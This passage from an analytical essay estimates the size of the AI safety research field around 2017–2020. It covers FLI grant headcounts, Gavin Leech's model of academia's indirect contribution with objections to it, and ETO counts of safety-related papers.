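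These figures help fill a gap in the organisations' records, which give no number for technical researchers at other universities. Four of the 21 technical grants went to people those records already cover: Benja Fallenstein's team at MIRI, Stuart Russell at CHAI, Owain Evans at FHI and Paul Christiano, who had since joined OpenAI. The other 17 projects received $2.54 million, or about $850,000 a year over three years. At $60,000 per person, this would pay for 14 people. If a graduate student cost more than that, as Open Philanthropy thought, the true number was lower. The calculation leaves out any time professors spent on the projects while on university salaries.

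Some of the 14 may not have been doing new work. By the time of its review, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers who described a project as AI safety but carried on with what they would have done anyway. It named no examples, and the project summaries don't make clear whether any of the 14 did this. For instance, André Platzer had already developed a verification tool and used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. His FLI project would extend the tool to systems that relied more heavily on AI. A reader could see this as a continuation of his existing research or as the sort of change that FLI wanted to pay for.

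Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the programme before moving to Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and that they probably would not have happened without FLI. He had little confidence in these judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work without the money.

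FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme by the time of the review, or about 29 a year, including papers on subjects other than alignment. Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer papers for the whole field in 2017, so they probably missed much of the grantees' work or classed it as another subject.

### Leech's case for a larger field

Gavin Leech, the doctoral student who made his own count of the field in 2020, thought the usual figures left out many academics who were doing relevant research without calling it alignment. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he quoted Wiblin's "fewer than 100" and Farquhar's $9.09m, and said he had decided to work on AI safety partly because of numbers like these, but had since concluded that they were too low.

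Leech's argument depends on two overlaps. The first is between making AI systems more capable and making current ones safe. If a little noise can reliably break a system, fixing the fault makes it both safer and more useful. The second is between making current systems safe and aligning much more advanced ones. Methods for seeing inside a trained model help with both, and Leech noted that they were central to six of 11 alignment proposals in a recent summary. Academic AI is so large that, even if each overlap is small, its total contribution to alignment could match the dedicated field's.

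He expressed the share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety as:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research on capabilities.
- S is the share on short-term safety.
- CS is the fraction of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety.

Leech multiplied this share by his estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then discounted the result by 80%, counting five academics doing relevant work as one dedicated safety researcher. He meant the final figure as a lower bound. It leaves out companies, other academic disciplines and the best-known university safety groups, such as FHI and CHAI, which he counted as part of the dedicated field.

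The inputs in this example are illustrative and don't come from Leech. Suppose 90% of academic AI research is on capabilities and 5% is on short-term safety. Suppose 5% of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and 10% of short-term safety work overlaps with long-term safety. The relevant share is then (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.0095, or just under 1%. This gives 798 to 979 academics, equivalent to 160 to 196 dedicated researchers after the discount.

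The last overlap, SL, appears in both halves of the formula, so the result rises or falls in direct proportion to it. Changing only that input gives these results:

| Short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety | Academics doing relevant work | Equivalent after the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 to 98 | 16 to 20 |
| 10% | 798 to 979 | 160 to 196 |
| 50% | 3,990 to 4,893 | 798 to 979 |

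Leech counted about 300 people in the dedicated field. Academia would add hardly anyone to that count in the first row, more than half that number in the second, and roughly three times that number in the third. Experts could defend any of the three inputs. Leech was confident that academics made a notable contribution, but had little confidence in his particular estimates.

The model describes 2020. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. If the number of academics doubled at a steady rate over those five years, it was about a third lower in 2017 than in 2020, and the middle row would give 105 to 129. That is still more than most published headcounts, but a hundred "equivalent" researchers in the model represent 500 academics whose work happens to help with alignment, and perhaps none of them worked on it full-time.

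### Objections and replies

Several commenters thought that 80% was too small a discount. One argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people working on something else will seldom solve its central problems. This commenter guessed that dedicated researchers produced about 70% of the work's value. If there were 300 of them, everyone else contributed as much as about 130 more would have. In the example above, that requires a discount of 84% to 87% if SL is 10%, but about 97% if SL is 50%. The two sides could therefore agree on academia's total contribution and still disagree about the discount, if they assumed different values of SL.

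Another commenter asked how much usefulness a project loses when the researcher has never heard of the risk. The loss might be as little as 10% or as much as 98%. Raising the discount from 80% to 98% reduces the middle row of the table to 16 to 20 people, the same result as cutting the overlap from 10% to 1%.

Leech agreed that some parts of the problem might gain less than others from indirect work, but he was wary of adding more inputs to a model that already had many. He also accepted that headcount is a poor measure of contribution; he had used it because it was relatively easy. He asked whether anyone knew of a review that ranked contributions to alignment by their value, but nobody in the discussion supplied one.

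Leech's examples of useful academic work included inverse reinforcement learning (working out what someone wants from how they behave) and adversarial training (exposing a system to inputs designed to fool it). A critic pointed out that Leech had found nine such contributions from two decades of academic research, and had then named two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were just ones he had come across, and that a specialist could presumably find many more. That is fair, but the comparison remains unsettled because nobody searched both literatures in the same way.

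Todd objected that most causes benefit from research done for other reasons, so counting such research would make AI safety look less neglected only if AI safety benefits more than other causes do. Leech thought the absolute amount still mattered, because people already in the field need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join them. He mostly agreed with his critics about priorities, and even with the academics included, he considered safety work tiny compared with capabilities work.

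The model may also leave out too much. A commenter who was helping hospitals test AI in radiology said that every company trying to use the technology had to deal with unreliable models and had strong commercial reasons to fix them. Leech accepted that industry mattered more than his model allowed. He later concluded that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound, which seems about right. Adjacent research did make the problem less neglected than a headcount of 50 suggests, but his model cannot show by how much.

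### Safety's share of AI papers

Counting papers by topic avoids guessing at overlaps. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 safety-related articles were published from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The number published each year grew by 315% over the period. If it grew by the same percentage each year, about 2,200 of the articles date from 2017.

The definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring, and the testing of systems in use, so three of the four researchers in the first table would qualify whatever their motives, as would many FLI grantees. But it may exclude some alignment work, too. ETO normally leaves out research agendas and surveys of researchers, and is less likely to include public policy or papers that mainly reframe a problem. It would probably exclude *Concrete Problems in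 AI Safety* as a research agenda, and might exclude some of MIRI's more abstract papers.

ETO's *Documentation* explains how a computer model sorted the articles. Staff first labelled 2,806 of them by hand. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these using the same written definition, and the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time. In tests, about 73% of the articles the model selected were about safety, and it found about 80% of those it should have. These errors nearly cancel out, so correcting for both would only reduce the 30,000 to about 27,500. The estimate for 2017 is less reliable because the model was trained partly on publication year. If it treated older articles as less likely to be about safety, it found too few from 2017, and the growth since then is overstated.

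Later updates give similar shares. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, again about 2% of AI research. The latest data, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety articles with American authors. ETO gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about two million AI articles in all, so safety's share would be nearly 3%.

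A narrower definition of safety gives a much smaller share. Another analysis used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and counted fairness, explainability and reliability separately from safety. It found nine safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of the total. By 2026 the share had risen to 8.3%.

Leech forecast that academia would eventually do far more safety research than the dedicated field. In the same analysis, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth in these papers therefore came from outside the dedicated field, as Leech expected. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* takes nearly the opposite view, that AI companies and well-funded non-profits are increasingly doing the work in place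 of universities. Conference papers leave out the research that companies keep private or publish on their own websites.
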